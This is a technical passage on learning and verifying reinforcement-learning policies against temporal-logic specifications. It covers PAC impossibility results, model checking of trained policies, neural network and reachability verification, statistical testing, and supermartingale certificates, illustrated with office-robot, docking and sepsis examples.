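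The proof begins with the requirement $\mathbf{F}\,h$, "eventually reach state $h$":

1. Take two environments with the same three states, $g$, $h$ and $q$. The agent starts in $g$ and can never leave $h$ or $q$. In the first environment, action $a_1$ leads from $g$ to $h$ with probability $p$, and $a_2$ leads from $g$ to $q$ with probability $p$. Otherwise the agent stays in $g$. In the second environment, the two actions are swapped.
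2. In each environment, some policy reaches $h$ with probability 1. But the satisfaction probabilities of any single policy in the two environments add up to 1, because the action by which the agent leaves $g$ leads to $h$ in one environment and to $q$ in the other. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, no policy is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best in both.
3. A sample in which the agent never leaves $g$ is equally likely in both environments. After such a sample, the algorithm's chances of returning a near-optimal policy in the two environments add up to at most 1, so in one of them the chance is at most one half.
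4. A sample of $N$ transitions contains no exit from $g$ with probability at least $(1-p)^N$. In at least one environment, the algorithm therefore fails with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

5. For $\delta$ below one half, this bound tends to infinity as $p$ tends to zero. Since $N$ may not depend on $p$, no choice of $N$ works for every environment.

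For $\delta = 0.05$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, the bound is about 2.3 million samples. This is lower than the 3 million in the landing example because an algorithm that has not observed the event can still guess correctly half the time.

To extend the result to other formulas, Yang and colleagues relabel the states so that satisfying the formula amounts to reaching $h$. For $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{stairs}$, only $q$ gets the label "stairs". For $\mathbf{GF}\,\text{delivery}$, $g$ and $h$ get the label "delivery" and $q$ does not. The relabelling depends on what they call an uncommittable trace, an infinite trace for which no finite prefix settles whether the formula holds. One kind satisfies the formula, but after any number of steps it could continue in a way that violates it. For $\mathbf{GF}\,\text{delivery}$, a trace with a delivery at every step is of this kind, because the deliveries could stop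 at any point. The other kind violates the formula, but after any number of steps it could continue in a way that satisfies it. An endless wait for a first delivery is an example for $\mathbf{F}\,\text{delivery}$. They use Rabin automata to show that every formula outside the guarantee class has an uncommittable trace of the satisfying kind, and every formula outside the safety class has one of the violating kind. The finitary formulas are exactly those in both classes, so the construction covers all the others, though complicated formulas need chains of states in place of $g$, $h$ and $q$.

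Safety is therefore as hard to learn with a guarantee as liveness. A fall is visible as soon as it happens, but this helps a learner only if a fall occurs in the data. Alur and colleagues independently proved that safety requirements as a class have no PAC algorithm, a result that needs only one counterexample. The theorem of Yang and colleagues applies to each formula separately, so it identifies exactly which formulas can be learned with a guarantee.

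Better exploration or more computing time would not help either, because the proof also covers algorithms that have unlimited computing time and can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state.

In the other direction, a finitary formula translates into a finite automaton, and the product of this automaton with the environment gives a reward of 1 on acceptance. An existing PAC algorithm for finite-horizon rewards can then learn the policy. The bound is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, but it includes terms in $H^3$ and $H^4$, and the size of the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

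### The effect on existing algorithms

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 algorithms, combining five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three learning rules. Those five ways included the sink construction and the scheme with two discount factors described earlier. In the three-state environment, they varied $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and the sample size from 10 to 100,000. They ran each setting repeatedly and estimated how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best satisfaction probability.

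For every $p$, this success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 as the sample grew, but the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate increased steeply as $p$ fell. The theoretical minimum for that rate rises from about 15 samples at $p = 0.1$ to about 1,600 at $p = 0.001$. A grid world where the agent sometimes failed to move showed the same dependence on transition probabilities. These experiments can't establish the impossibility, since each environment became learnable with enough data, but they show that the dependence on $p$ matters for published algorithms at ordinary probabilities, well above one in a million. An engineer who doesn't know $p$ can't tell which of the measured curves applies.

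### Knowing something about the environment

One remedy is to keep the original specification and add a known lower bound on the transition probabilities. If every possible transition has a probability of at least one in a million, 3 million trials settle the landing example with 95% confidence. Brázdil and colleagues used such a bound in 2014 to obtain PAC guarantees for reachability. The bound has to come from a source other than the data, such as the programmer who wrote the simulator, because an environment with even rarer events could produce the same sample. Safety guarantees based on a learned model need a comparable assumption.

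Knowing which transitions are possible, without their probabilities, is not enough in general, though it would also settle the landing example by showing which action can fail. If one action leads to the goal with probability $p$, to a dead end with probability $2p$, and otherwise stays in the same state, and a second action swaps the first two probabilities, then both actions have the same possible transitions. Yet repeating the first satisfies the specification with probability 1/3 and repeating the second with probability 2/3, however small $p$ is. A sample with no exit from the state does not show which action is better.

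*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) instead assumes a bound on how long the environment takes to show its permanent behaviour. Under a fixed policy, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps returning to every state in that set. The $\varepsilon$-recurrence time $T$ is the number of steps within which, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the run has visited every state of such a set twice. For an MDP, $T$ is the largest value over all policies that always choose the same action in the same state.

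Their algorithm treats every action it has tried too few times as if it led straight to success. The best policy in this optimistic model therefore seeks out unfamiliar actions, and the algorithm stops when its current policy can meet none within $T$ steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is within $6\varepsilon$ of the best satisfaction probability. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the sample bound is proportional to

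$$\frac{|S|^3\,|A|\,T^3}{\varepsilon^4},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions.

This is polynomial, but $T$ is large when the event is rare. On the landing, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $T$ is about 3 million steps, and the bound contains its cube. Even small cases require many samples. In one experiment, the product had 12 states, 4 actions and a recurrence time of 19. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the theory requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state, and guarantees only that the policy is within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes. Every policy that Perez and colleagues observed at this setting was optimal, so the bound is probably far from tight.

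They also derive an upper limit on $T$ from the smallest transition probability, but it contains that probability raised to the power of the number of states. For 480 states and a smallest probability of 0.001, the limit has more than 1,400 digits. A direct estimate of $T$ is therefore much more useful, if an engineer can justify one.

Work from 2026 extends this approach to games. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) uses the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps taken to reach the target. If a bound on this distance is known, two opposing players can learn near-optimal strategies from a polynomial number of samples, even with separate algorithms and private information. They must cooperate during training, because an opponent who ended every practice game immediately would prevent any learning.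 *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) covers games in which players move simultaneously. Its infinite-horizon guarantee requires an assumption that gives play an effective finite horizon.

### Changing what the agent has to learn

A second remedy changes the specification so that the distant future matters little or not at all. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a general condition for this to work. An objective, which assigns each infinite trace a score, is uniformly continuous if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a horizon $H$ such that any two traces with the same first $H$ labels have scores within $\varepsilon$. Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable, because an algorithm can ignore everything after step $H$ and solve a finite-horizon problem. If a program can also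 compute the score to any desired accuracy, it can compute $H$ too, and learning needs only a bounded amount of computation.

An LTL formula gives each trace a score of 0 or 1, so two scores that differ by less than 1 are equal. An LTL formula is therefore uniformly continuous exactly when the first $H$ labels decide the outcome, which is what makes a formula finitary. For objectives in general, uniform continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary, although Yang and colleagues know of no objective in the earlier literature that is learnable without it.

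Discounted reward machines meet the condition. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, everything after step 917 adds less than 0.01 to the return. The scheme with two discount factors also meets it if both are fixed. If the larger one is 0.99999, a horizon of about 460,000 steps gives the same precision. Geometric LTL meets it too, because each temporal operator expires after a random time, so "eventually" might mean "within ten steps on average".

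The guarantee then applies to the substitute objective. Suppose the robot on the landing earns $1-\gamma$ for each step it stays upstairs, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The safe action scores 1 and the risky one 0.9999. A PAC algorithm with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ may return the risky action and still satisfy its guarantee, even though a robot that follows it is certain to fall eventually. The discount factor needed to separate the two actions depends on $p$, as it did for the short and long routes.

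A finite horizon makes it clearer what the engineer is giving up. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* reports that many researchers use finite variants of LTL because infinite-horizon properties are difficult to learn. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, also covers only finite-length episodes. A finite horizon may be the right requirement for a robot with a limited service life, but it can still require a lot of data. To keep the risk of a fall below 1% over a million steps, the engineer has to detect a failure rate of about one in 100 million per step, which takes roughly 300 million trials for 95% confidence.

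### Giving up the stopping time

An algorithm that runs indefinitely can be guaranteed only to become optimal at some point, but this requires neither changing the specification nor assuming a bound. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) achieve this by guessing the smallest transition probability. In stage $k$, their algorithm assumes that this probability is at least $1/2^k$ and uses the same value for the tolerated error and the failure probability. If the true minimum is one in a million, the assumption holds from stage 20 on. Later, the tolerated error also falls below the gap between the best policies and the next best, so any policy within that error of the optimum is optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, as in the average-reward algorithm described earlier, so with probability 1 the algorithm returns only optimal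 policies after some finite stage. However, it can't report when it has reached that stage.

In practice, a worst-case bound on the gap does not help predict the stage. For an environment with three states, two actions and probabilities given in millionths, the bound is about $10^{-77}$, and the tolerated error first falls below it at stage 258. The true gap is 1 in the two environments of the impossibility proof.

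On nine benchmark models, the policies settled at a median of stage 2. In one model, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the satisfaction probability began to converge only around stage 16. Palasamudram and colleagues could recognise the early policies as optimal because they knew the correct answers. An engineer working in an unknown environment would have had a good policy long before having evidence that it was good.

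This algorithm has to estimate a model of the environment. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) avoids that by using Q-learning without a discount factor. Its convergence proof relies on the expected time until an episode ends, where the usual proof relies on discounting. The method needs no numerical bound, but it assumes that no policy can keep the agent forever among states where the outcome is still open. The environments in the impossibility proof meet this condition, but the landing does not, because the safe action keeps the robot there forever. A standard construction removes such regions by merging each into a single state, but applying it to the landing requires knowing which action is safe. Chang and Bansal conclude that convergence in the limit is close to the best guarantee available, because PAC guarantees for restricted classes of environments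 depend on quantities that the learner cannot observe.

An algorithm can also stop after a fixed time and return a policy with a bound on its error. Ashok and colleagues proposed such an algorithm for guarantee properties in 2019. The bound tightens when the data are informative, but in the worst case it is 1, which holds trivially for every policy.

### Fixed policies and known models

The impossibility theorem concerns the search for a near-optimal policy in an unknown environment. It does not imply that learned policies are usually bad, and the benchmark results suggest that good ones often appear early. It also does not limit the verification of a fixed policy on a known model. Testing a fixed policy by sampling in an unknown environment has a similar difficulty with rare events, but no samples are needed when a model lists the transition probabilities. If the listed probability of slipping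 is 0 with locked wheels and one in a billion with motor balancing, a computer can directly calculate satisfaction probabilities of 1 and 0, respectively.

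## Checking a trained policy against a specification

When a finite model lists every transition probability, checking a fixed policy is a calculation with a definite answer:

1. Form the product of the environment with a deterministic automaton for the specification, and let the policy fix the action in each state. The result is a Markov chain.
2. Find every set of states that a run can never leave once it has entered, and in which every state can reach every other. The technical name is a bottom strongly connected component, but "final loop" will do here.
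3. Decide which final loops are accepting.
4. Compute the probability of reaching an accepting one.

With probability 1, a run of a finite chain enters a final loop and then takes every transition in it infinitely often, so the transitions in the loop determine whether the automaton accepts the run. Under a Büchi condition, the loop is accepting if it contains an accepting transition. Under a Streett condition, it is accepting if, for each pair $(R_i, G_i)$, it contains a transition from $G_i$ or none from $R_i$.

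Suppose the robot starts in a storeroom with a narrow doorway. On each attempt it gets through with probability 0.19, bounces back with probability 0.8, and wedges itself behind the door with probability 0.01. Once through, it circles forever between the mailroom and the two desks, delivering to both. Once wedged, it spins its wheels forever. The chain has two final loops, and the probability $x$ of reaching the good one satisfies

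$$x = 0.19 \cdot 1 + 0.8\,x + 0.01 \cdot 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{0.19}{0.2} = 0.95.$$

A larger chain has one such equation for each state from which reaching an accepting loop is possible but not certain, and a computer solves the equations together.

The robot satisfies "deliver again and again" with probability 0.95, which meets a threshold of 0.9 but not one of 0.99. It satisfies the stairwell requirement with probability 1, because it never reaches the stairs. If it ignored desk B in the good loop while B kept sending requests, it would still satisfy the delivery requirement with probability 0.95, but it would satisfy strong fairness with probability 0.

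The automaton should be deterministic. With a nondeterministic automaton, a policy that commits to "parked forever" too early can make the product reject a run that satisfies the requirement, so the calculated value is only a lower bound on the satisfaction probability.

### Building only the states a policy reaches

A full model of the environment includes the results of every action, most of which a trained policy never takes. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) leaves out the actions the policy doesn't take. It starts from the initial state, queries the neural network for an action and adds only the states to which that action can lead. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear, then passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. The network's size and architecture don't matter, because the tool uses only the network's outputs.

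These are some of the results of Gross and colleagues, obtained on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| Environment | States in full MDP | Transitions in full MDP | States in chain | Transitions in chain | Building (s) | Checking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | 5 | under 1 |
| James Bond (Atari) | 172,032 | 3,182,592 | 159,744 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 | under 1 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 | 226 |
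| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 211,956,692 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 | 314 |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 | failed |

The taxi policy reaches only 3% of the states, but the policy for the collision task, in which an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles, reaches almost all of them. On the 10 × 10 grid, its chain has exactly $100^3$ states, one for each way of placing three objects on 100 squares. Fixing one action per state still removes three quarters of the transitions, which was enough for the chain to fit in memory, while Storm ran out of memory on the full model. On the 12 × 12 grid, the chain was also too large, so an engineer has to simplify the model, find more memory or verify the task in parts.

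Policies that randomise produce larger chains. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) reports that, in a model of the Atari game *Crazy Climber*, the chain for a deterministic policy had 8,192 states and took 146 seconds, while the chain for a stochastic policy had 40,960 states and took 1,313 seconds. The full MDP also had 40,960 states, but Storm handled it in 0.4 seconds, presumably because it had no neural network to query. Building the chain therefore saves time only when the full model is too large to handle directly. The probability of a collision was 0 for the deterministic policy and 1 for the stochastic one. Many networks output a probability for each action, so an engineer can run them by sampling from those probabilities or by always taking the most likely action. A proof about the deterministic version does not apply to a robot that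 samples its actions.

Model checking can show how a trained policy compares with the best and worst possible policies. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used a benchmark MDP with 717 states and 25 actions, built from about 17,000 patient records. Each action combines a dose of intravenous fluid with a dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. Model checking of the full MDP showed that the probability of survival is between 0.633 and 0.8751 under any policy. The trained policy's survival probability matched the maximum. The Markov chain it induced reached every state but had only 35,045 transitions, compared with 112,821 in the full MDP.

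Gross then removed the network's inputs one at a time and checked the policy again. The survival probability depended mostly on one input, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. The policy may therefore have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This is harmless within the model but could hurt patients in a hospital. The benchmark's designers warn against drawing medical conclusions from it.

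COOL-MC needs a discrete set of actions and a policy without memory, so if a policy was trained with a reward machine, an engineer has to check it on the product MDP.

### Checking one decision at a time

Lidar readings and joint angles are real numbers, so no tool can visit every possible input. Step-wise verification checks a whole region of inputs at once, but for a single decision. For a network $f$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of forbidden outputs, it asks whether

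$$\exists x \in X:\; f(x) \in Y.$$

In the obstacle example from Marzari and colleagues, the network outputs a score for each of "forward", "left" and "right", and the robot takes the action with the highest score. $X$ is a box around the obstacle's sensor reading, large enough to include the sensor noise. $Y$ contains all outputs where "forward" scores at least as high as both "left" and "right".

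One way to check the property is to search for a counterexample, which is an input in $X$ that produces an output in $Y$, the set of outputs that violate the property. A solver takes the network's equations and the constraints for $X$ and $Y$, and either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. Another way is bound propagation, which computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer, and ends with a set that contains every output the network can produce from $X$. The property holds if this set doesn't overlap $Y$ and fails if the set lies entirely inside $Y$. If the set overlaps $Y$ only partly, the result is inconclusive.

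Suppose a network has an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -x)$. The score of "forward" minus that of the best alternative is $h_1 + h_2 - 1.5$. Each neuron ranges from 0 to 1, so simple bound propagation gives a maximum of 0.5 and can't rule out "forward". But the two neurons are never positive together, so their sum is $|x|$, which is at most 1, and the true maximum is −0.5. If the tool splits the input range at zero, one neuron is zero in each half, and the same method proves that the robot never chooses "forward". Splitting inconclusive regions and bounding each part is called branch and bound.

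In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially with the number of ReLU neurons. A ReLU computes $\max(0, z)$, which equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so a network with 40 ReLUs can have up to $2^{40}$ combinations of these two cases, or about a trillion. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth on every network. Verifiers succeed in practice because most neurons stay in one case throughout a small input region, and because good bounds eliminate many combinations at once.

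*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools for verifying neural networks. α,β-CROWN came first. It bounds the output between linear functions of the input, tightens these bounds by gradient ascent on a graphics processor and adds branch and bound. NeuralSAT, which came second, works more like a logic solver. When it finds an impossible combination of neuron behaviours, it learns a rule that excludes similar combinations. A correct answer scored 10 points, "unknown" scored none and a wrong answer lost 150. On networks trained by reinforcement learning, Marzari and colleagues found that tools based on bound propagation scaled better than exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

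Some newer tools map the whole region of inputs that lead to a forbidden action, so engineers can see where the policy needs more training. Mapping this region is even harder than checking whether any such input exists. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while the approximate tool PREMAP covered 90.8% of the region in 12.8 seconds.

### Why safe decisions can lead to a fall

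Suppose a verifier has proved that the robot brakes on every sensor reading that shows the stairwell within 1 metre. The robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 1.125 metres to stop. If it starts braking at 1 metre, as verified, and keeps braking, it still goes over the edge at half a metre per second.

The proof is correct, but the property leaves out the braking distance, which belongs to the environment. A verifier can also raise a false alarm by finding an input that would make the robot drive towards the stairs but that never occurs in any run.

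Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods by whether their guarantees are formal or probabilistic, how strong those guarantees are, and whether they cover one step or many. Only three entries in their table of tools cover many steps, and all three of the manager's requirements span many steps.

### Following sets of states over time

Closed-loop reachability, which VESPA carries out with boxes, combines the policy with a model of the environment's motion. It starts from a set $R_0$ of possible initial states. If $F(s, a)$ is the state that follows $s$ after action $a$, each new set must satisfy

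$$R_{t+1} \supseteq \{F(s, \pi(s)) : s \in R_t\}.$$

If none of the sets $R_0, \dots, R_T$ touches the stairwell, no run that starts in $R_0$ enters it within $T$ steps. To prove that the robot reaches a goal in time, one must show that some set $R_t$ lies entirely inside the goal.

The computed sets are larger than necessary, and the excess can grow at every step. Suppose a robot's signed distance from the centre of the corridor is $x$ and its policy moves it by $u = -0.5x$. The new distance is $x + u = 0.5x$, so the distance halves at every step. A tool that stores $x$ and $u$ as separate ranges starts with $x$ between −1 and 1 and $u$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and computes a new range for $x$ from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the computed range extends to about 58 in each direction, while the true distance is at most 0.001. The range grows because the tool ignores that $u$ depends on $x$.

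Better tools keep that connection. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four that took part in an annual comparison: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. CROWN-Reach bounds the network's output by linear functions of the state and combines them with Taylor models, which describe the environment's motion by a polynomial plus an error interval. It also splits the set of initial states when its bounds are too loose. CORA first simulates random runs, since a proof attempt is pointless if one violates the requirement.

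The 12 benchmarks show the current scale of such proofs. In one, a car controlled by a five-layer network with 20 neurons per layer must keep a safe distance for five seconds, or 50 decisions, after the car in front brakes. Another requires a proof that a small vehicle reaches its goal within ten seconds from initial positions that differ by at most 0.05 in each coordinate. *POLAR-Express* (2023) analysed a spacecraft docking task over 120 control steps and checked only the safety requirement.

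A proof for 120 steps does not cover step 121. But if a later set of reachable states lies entirely inside an earlier one, all subsequent states stay within the sets already computed, and the guarantee holds forever. Over-approximation often prevents this by making the sets too large to fit inside earlier ones. A reachability tool of this kind also includes every possible outcome, however unlikely, so it cannot distinguish a 0.001 probability that the landing policy reaches the stairs from a 0.5 probability.

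A policy with a recurrent network bases its decisions partly on hidden values that carry information from earlier steps, so verification must also track the set of possible hidden values. Marzari and colleagues point out that the usual approximations include hidden values that no real history could produce, which leads to more false alarms.

### k-induction

Ordinary induction tries to prove that safety is an invariant, meaning that the robot starts in a safe state and every step from a safe state leads to another safe state. Such a proof covers runs of any length without following them from the start. The attempt often fails because some safe state leads to an unsafe one, even though the robot never reaches that safe state.

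Suppose that under the robot's policy, square $c$ leads to $d$ and $d$ leads to the stairs, but no square leads to $c$, and the robot starts elsewhere. The robot never falls, but ordinary induction fails at $d$. With k-induction, we prove two statements for some number $k$:

- In every run, the first $k$ states are safe.
- Whenever $k$ consecutive states are safe, the next one is safe too.

For $k = 2$, the second statement still fails, because the safe states $c$ and $d$ lead in turn to the stairs. For $k = 3$, it holds, because no safe state comes before $c$. When the policy is a neural network, the solver receives $k$ linked copies of the network and the environment, so each increase in $k$ makes the query larger.

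The same idea can help prove liveness, using a measure of how far the robot is from the goal. The measure need not fall at every step, as long as it never goes below zero and falls by at least a fixed amount $\epsilon$ every $k$ steps until the robot reaches the goal. The next section covers such functions of the state.

### A spacecraft that has to dock

Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, tried this on a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another in two dimensions. The distance to the target does not always fall, because a spacecraft may first have to cancel its speed in the wrong direction. They therefore used a weaker condition. Let $d_t = |x_t| + |y_t|$ measure the distance after $t$ steps, and let $v_t$ be the corresponding sum for the velocities. From every state, for some $k$,

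$$d_k < d_0 - \epsilon \quad\text{or}\quad v_k < v_0 - \epsilon.$$

If the distance never decreased, the speed would have to fall by more than $\epsilon$ again and again until it was negative, which is impossible. The spacecraft must therefore move towards its target at some point.

The original network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verification was slow, and for many regions it failed because the solver found counterexamples for every $k$ that Mandal and colleagues tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft started less than a metre from the target, moved steadily away and turned round only after many steps. Mandal and colleagues cut each hidden layer to 20 neurons, switched to ReLU neurons, removed some of the inputs and changed the reward to encourage direct approaches. They then took the states whose positions were within 25 metres of the target along each axis and divided them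 into 71 regions.

The condition held in all 71 regions, with $k$ between 1 and 12. The solver took between 0.02 and 4,296 seconds per region, with a median of 1.76 seconds and an average of 194 seconds, for a total of just under four hours. The regions near the target were the hardest.

This does not prove that the spacecraft docks. Mandal and colleagues state that the spacecraft might start towards the target without continuing to get closer, and they left the missing property to future work. The solver also checked only states within fixed limits on position and speed, so the argument needs a proof that the spacecraft stays within those limits.

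Their attempts at reachability analysis failed on the same task. In one attempt, they divided the states into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could lead to the second. If the arrows form no cycle and the spacecraft can't leave the grid, it must reach the target. But they kept finding cycles, even with smaller cells. These cycles blocked the proof, although a cycle may combine steps from different runs and so doesn't prove that any single run loops forever.

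A companion paper, *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), did prove docking by training a suitable function of the state together with the controller. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), an account of the wider project, calls the verification of the docking network state of the art, but says it shows that current methods are limited to systems with few inputs and actions and fairly simple dynamics.

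### Sampling runs of a fixed policy

Statistical checking avoids these limits by running the policy many times and counting failures. By the same calculation as for the one-in-a-million fall, a policy with a failure rate of at least 0.001 has at most a 5% chance of completing 2,995 independent runs without a failure. About 3,000 runs without a failure are therefore enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001. If one run fails, the same conclusion requires about 4,740 runs in total.

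Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 18,400 runs are always enough to estimate a satisfaction probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network or the environment, and the engineer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

The 95% confidence level describes the reliability of the test, and it holds only if the runs are independent and resemble the robot's actual use. It also requires choosing the policy before the test. If an engineer tests 20 versions that each fail on average once in 1,000 runs, using 2,995 new runs for each, the chance that at least one passes with no failures is 64%.

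Each run also has to end, so the result applies only to runs of the length tested. With runs of 500 steps, a robot that falls down the stairs with probability one in ten million per step has an 86% chance of passing the 3,000-run test. It would be correct to conclude that the robot fails in fewer than one run in 1,000, but if it ran forever, it would eventually fall with probability 1.

A finite run cannot show whether the policy meets the requirement "deliver again and again". Counting a run as a success if it contains a delivery in the last 100 steps would test a different requirement.

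Sampling can still help with infinite runs if the engineer has a list of all possible transitions, which must come from a model but need not include probabilities. In the storeroom example, the list shows what happens once the robot is through the doorway or wedged behind the door, so a simulation can stop at that point, after five attempts on average. The share of runs that get through is then a valid estimate of the probability of endless deliveries, which is 0.95.

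## Certificates that prove properties over infinite time

A certificate lets us prove a property of infinite runs by checking single steps. It is a function that assigns a number to each state, together with conditions on how that number may change in one step. If the conditions hold in every state the agent can reach, they hold at every step of every run. By contrast, sampling needs runs that end, and reachability analysis usually covers only a fixed number of steps.

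### Ranking functions

The idea comes from proofs that programs terminate. If each round of a loop lowers a whole number by at least 1, and the number cannot go below zero, the loop must end. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, calls such a quantity a ranking function and compares it with the Lyapunov functions of control theory, which decrease like stored energy as a system settles at its resting point.

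Chance complicates the argument, because the quantity may then fall only on average. Suppose a robot is $k$ cells from its base. At each step it moves one cell closer with probability 0.8, and otherwise its wheels slip and it stays where it is. With $W(k) = k$,

$$\mathbb{E}[W(s') \mid s] = 0.8\,(k-1) + 0.2\,k = k - 0.8,$$

where $s$ is the current state and $s'$ the next one. $W$ starts at $k$ and cannot go below zero, so its total expected fall is at most $k$. Each step before the robot arrives contributes 0.8 to that total, so the expected number of steps is at most $k/0.8$, or 12.5 from ten cells away. A waiting time with a finite average is finite with probability 1, so the robot reaches its base with probability 1.

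A random quantity $W$ is a supermartingale if its expected next value never exceeds its current value. If $W$ is also non-negative and falls in expectation by at least a fixed $\epsilon > 0$ at each step until the agent reaches a target, it is a ranking supermartingale, and the expected number of steps to the target from state $s$ is at most $W(s)/\epsilon$. The proof does not require listing the states, so it works for a corridor of any length, even an infinite one.

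### Barrier functions

A safety proof needs a function that cannot rise, rather than one that must fall. Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, state the standard rule. Let $X$ be the set of safe states and let $V$ be a non-negative function with

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s] \le V(s) \;\text{ for } s \in X, \qquad V(s) \ge 1 \;\text{ for } s \notin X.$$

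Then a run that starts in $s_0$ stays in $X$ forever with probability at least $1 - V(s_0)$. If we stop each run when it leaves $X$, the expected value of $V$ never rises above $V(s_0)$. If a fraction $q$ of the runs leave $X$, they alone contribute at least $q$ to this expected value, so $q$ is at most $V(s_0)$. Control engineers call a function like $V$ a barrier certificate.

Suppose a robot works in a long corridor that begins at the stairs. From $k$ cells away, each step takes it one cell further from the stairs with probability 0.8 and one cell closer with probability 0.2. The function $V(k) = 0.25^k$ equals 1 at the stairs, and elsewhere its expected next value is

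$$0.8 \cdot 0.25^{k+1} + 0.2 \cdot 0.25^{k-1} = 0.25^k.$$

A robot that starts five cells away therefore falls with probability at most $0.25^5$, or about 0.001, however long it runs. For the office robot that crosses the landing on every delivery, the conditions require $V$ to be at least 1 at the start, so the rule shows only that the probability of never falling is at least 0. No higher bound is possible, because this robot is certain to fall eventually.

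The rule is also complete. If the probability of staying in $X$ forever is at least $p$, then some $V$ proves it. One such $V$ assigns to each state the probability of ever leaving $X$ from that state.

### The Streett conditions

Strong fairness needs a function that falls when a request is open and may rise again after a delivery. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, introduced such a function for Streett pairs and called it a Streett supermartingale. As before, a pair $(R, G)$ requires that a run which visits $R$ infinitely often also visits $G$ infinitely often. Here $R$ and $G$ are sets of states in the product of the environment and the automaton, with the policy fixed. The proof consists of a set $I$ of states, a function $W$ and two positive constants $\epsilon$ and $M$ that satisfy

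$$
\begin{aligned}
& s_0 \in I, \\
& \Pr(s' \in I \mid s) = 1 && \text{for } s \in I,\\
& W(s) \ge 0 && \text{for } s \in I,\\
& \mathbb{E}[W(s') \mid s] \le W(s) - \epsilon && \text{for } s \in I \text{ in } R \text{ but not in } G,\\
& \mathbb{E}[W(s') \mid s] \le W(s) && \text{for } s \in I \text{ in neither } R \text{ nor } G,\\
& \mathbb{E}[W(s') \mid s] \le W(s) + M && \text{for } s \in I \text{ in } G.
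\end{aligned}
$$

The set $I$, called the supporting invariant, contains every state the agent can reach. It often contains some unreachable states too, because the exact set of reachable states is usually too hard to compute. $W$ may take any values outside $I$.

Suppose desk B is never more than 20 cells away. While B has an open request, the robot moves one cell closer to the desk with probability 0.8 at each step and otherwise stays where it is. It delivers on arrival, and requests stay open until then. $R$ contains the states with an open request and $G$ those with a delivery. Let $W$ be the distance to the desk while a request is open, and 20 otherwise. With an open request, $W$ falls by 0.8 per step in expectation. Without one, $W$ stays at 20 or drops to the current distance when a request arrives. After a delivery, $W$ rises by at most 20. All the conditions hold with $\epsilon =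 0.8$ and $M = 20$.

If the occupants could withdraw a request after 20 steps, $W$ could jump from 3 back to 20, and the check would fail. The requirement would still hold with probability 1, because the robot would answer each request in time with probability at least $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. A failed check shows only that this $W$ is not a certificate.

### Why the conditions imply strong fairness

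From any state $s$ in $I$ until the next visit to $G$, the expected value of $W$ never rises, and each visit to $R$ lowers it by at least $\epsilon$. As in the argument for the robot returning to its base, the expected number of visits to $R$ in this period is at most $W(s)/\epsilon$, so the actual number is finite with probability 1.

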